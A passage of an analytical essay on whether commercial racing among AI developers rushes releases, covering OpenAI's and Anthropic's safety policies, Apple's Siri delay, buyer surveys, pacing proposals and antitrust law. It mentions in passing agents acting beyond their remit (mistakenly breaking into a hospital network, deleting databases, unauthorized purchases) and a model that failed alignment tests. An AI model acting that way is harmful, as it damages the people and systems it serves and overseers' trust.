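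The evidence that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o is stronger than the evidence of why it did. Windows Central recounts an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests, and that the team had little time to run them. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI may have chosen the date because of the conference, but a marketing plan or a promise to a partner could also explain a fixed launch date.

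Launch dates alone are even weaker evidence of companies' motives. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in the same week around the start of September 2026. About two weeks earlier, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the quiet among the leading developers to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. A reader judging by dates alone would have concluded that the companies had stopped competing in August and started again in September, when they may simply have spent August finishing their models.

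The same caution applies to Operator, the agent that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. Anthropic had offered developers a model that could use a computer in October 2024, and Google showed a prototype browser agent that December, a month before OpenAI launched Operator. These dates could mean that the three companies were racing, or that they had similar technology and reached the same point at about the same time. To tell the difference, an outsider would need OpenAI's launch plans from before and after its rivals' announcements.

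### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under the "Marginal risk" clause of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

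The reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give them. The reasoning works poorly for an agent's own failures, because a second unreliable agent adds more of them. If a rival's agent breaks into a hospital's network by mistake, OpenAI's agent could still make the same mistake at a hospital that uses it. The framework's safeguards cover both misuse and misaligned models, but the clause doesn't distinguish between them.

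OpenAI included its last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition only slows such a race. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective. If the rival has a similar clause that refers to a third developer, the rival may drop below 60%. The condition about overall risk is a stronger protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

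The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to put pressure on its standards, but not that this pressure has changed any particular release. The clause covers only severe harm, so OpenAI wouldn't need to invoke it to release an agent that makes careless shopping mistakes.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. That commitment was in the first version of its scaling policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

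The policy calls the reason a collective action problem. It says that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and work for the public benefit. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

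Competition was only one of the reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic listed three difficulties: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements by itself. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND report's finding that the highest standard of protection against model theft was "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would still have faced the first and third difficulties.

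The policy acknowledges that the situation it warns of, in which a responsible developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic changed its rule in anticipation of pressure, and the revision isn't evidence that it released any agent early. The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, says that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

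New commitments partly replace the old one, but they apply only to models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. These rules resemble the race model, in which the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead.

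Neither commitment to delay applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic added in April that it might still pause in such cases, and the policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but the people under pressure would still make the decision.

### Delays that a simple race doesn't explain

Getting to market first does not always matter most to a company, even when it has already advertised an agent. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would understand what was on the user's screen, search their messages and email, and take actions inside apps. It then used these features to advertise the iPhone 16. In March 2025 Apple said the features would take longer than expected and withdrew an advertisement that showed them.

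Bloomberg reported that a Siri executive had told staff the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. That June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told The Wall Street Journal that Siri had to be really reliable and that Apple hadn't achieved this in the time it had planned. Customers who had bought phones because of the advertisements sued.

Apple's finances may have made the decision easier. It earns most of its money from devices that people keep for years, so a week's delay in improving Siri probably costs it less than a similar delay would cost a company that sells only AI subscriptions. An assistant that sends a private photo to the wrong person could also hurt phone sales. In the timing model, that means a low L and a high s. Competition may still have pushed Apple to announce features before they were ready. This is again an inference from dates,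 as the announcement came a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch, when investors were asking what Apple would do about AI.

Companies that depend on AI for their income have held back too. Rivals had just released new models when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. However, some delays are not a company's own choice. Stan reported that the staggered release of GPT-5.6 followed a request from the US government.

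Competition can also spread good practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works, in which new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for the effect, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But a framework burdens a company much less than a postponed launch does, and Anthropic later withdrew the most burdensome promise in its own. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

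### What business customers ask for

Customers could slow the race by refusing to buy agents they don't trust. In July and August 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers and panel members whether their organizations let agents change live systems with automated checks but no human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share whose organizations already allowed this for some changes, or were working to allow it within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

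The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organizations that use autonomous agents. Even if those 118 were a random sample, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The sample wasn't random, because people chose to take part, and July's respondents were a separate group. A larger share of August's respondents made the final decision on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

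Another result suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a month, which is unlikely if the same companies answered both surveys. The fall in trust may therefore be partly due to a change in who answered. The fall is also mostly about plans, since in August only 32% of the organizations with agents actually allowed unreviewed changes. Two monthly surveys can't establish a trend or show why people became more cautious.

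Among organizations that test agents or other AI features before putting them into use, 61% had seen at least one pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the previous 12 months. Many buyers therefore have a recent reason to care about reliability. The figure isn't a failure rate, though, because an organization with one bad launch out of 50 counts the same as one with ten out of 50.

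Buyers who care about reliability change a developer's incentives only if they can compare products before they choose. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. An online shop that needed six weeks to establish the right answers for its refund test would have used more than half of that time before it could score the first model. Buyers who can't finish testing one version before the next arrives are likely to rely on benchmark scores and launch announcements, and then the developer with the earliest launch gains more than the one with the fewest failures. Buyers can avoid this by skipping versions or reusing most of their answer key, but if they buy first and find the failures later, the developer still keeps the sale.

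### Proposals to slow everyone down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request makes sense if each company would slow down as long as its rivals did too. Such an agreement needs a way to detect secret violations, and no company can build that alone.

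The letter's approach has two limits. Tools for verifying a slowdown won't bring one about unless governments or companies agree to use them. The letter also deals with how fast AI can build better AI, but an agent's reliability at launch depends on how long its developer tests and repairs it, so a company could train models more slowly and still release each one with too little testing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that a commercial race to the bottom could worsen AI's risks. He called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His second essay, from November, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development generally. Amodei opposes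 a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic's self-imposed wait is 14 days. Competition is one plausible reason for the difference. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors every day, but it falls behind much less if they all have to wait. In the timing model, a shared wait lowers L.

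This wait would start before a company uses a model in its own research, so it wouldn't directly delay sales to customers. It might encourage a company to release an agent sooner, to earn money from a model that its own researchers can't yet use. If lawmakers wanted more reliable agents, they would have to make release depend on test results, because a developer can let 90 days pass without fixing anything. A wait also affects only the companies that obey it. If a foreign rival is three months behind, a 90-day wait could use up most of the lead.

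Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader most. This is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write and enforce the rules, though it doesn't show that a slower pace would be wrong. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that a company's share price always falls when it delays a release.

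OpenAI also wants binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane would apply them only to the few companies with the most capable models, which spares small firms the cost of complying. But small firms' agents can also do damage, such as deleting databases, and these firms feel the same pressure to launch.

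Siegler also mentions a White House plan from the summer of 2026 to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal that same summer by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test models from across the industry. If a common test covered everyday failures, buyers could compare agents without running six weeks of tests themselves.

Lawmakers can also make developers pay for more of the harm their agents cause, through liability or mandatory refunds, without regulating release dates. In the timing model, raising the developer's share from a tenth to a half has a larger effect than halving the cost of waiting, and it works even when no rival cooperates. This approach is less effective for harms that nobody traces to the agent or that exceed what the company could pay.

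### The dispute over antitrust law

Competing companies that agree to delay their releases may break the law. US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between two rivals not to launch before March looks much like a cartel's promise to limit supply. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself could count as a harm.

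Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of such cases may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public, such as joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. After Anthropic raised the possibility in 2026 of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) wrote in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

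The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Public statements supporting the same policy are weaker evidence of an agreement than a private exchange of launch dates would be, but a lawsuit can make companies cautious long before a judge rules on it.

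Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a company in a safety meeting could learn when its rivals plan to launch and time its own launches or price changes accordingly. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

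Much of the cooperation that would make agents more reliable doesn't require companies to discuss release dates. Two developers can share a newly discovered prompt injection attack, or publish the same test of unauthorized purchases, and still compete to be the first to pass it. Guidance could permit this kind of exchange and forbid any discussion of launch plans, prices or customers. An agreement that neither company will release an agent until it passes the test is harder to defend, since the two could set a pass mark that keeps a smaller rival out. If Congress or a regulator set the pass mark, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.
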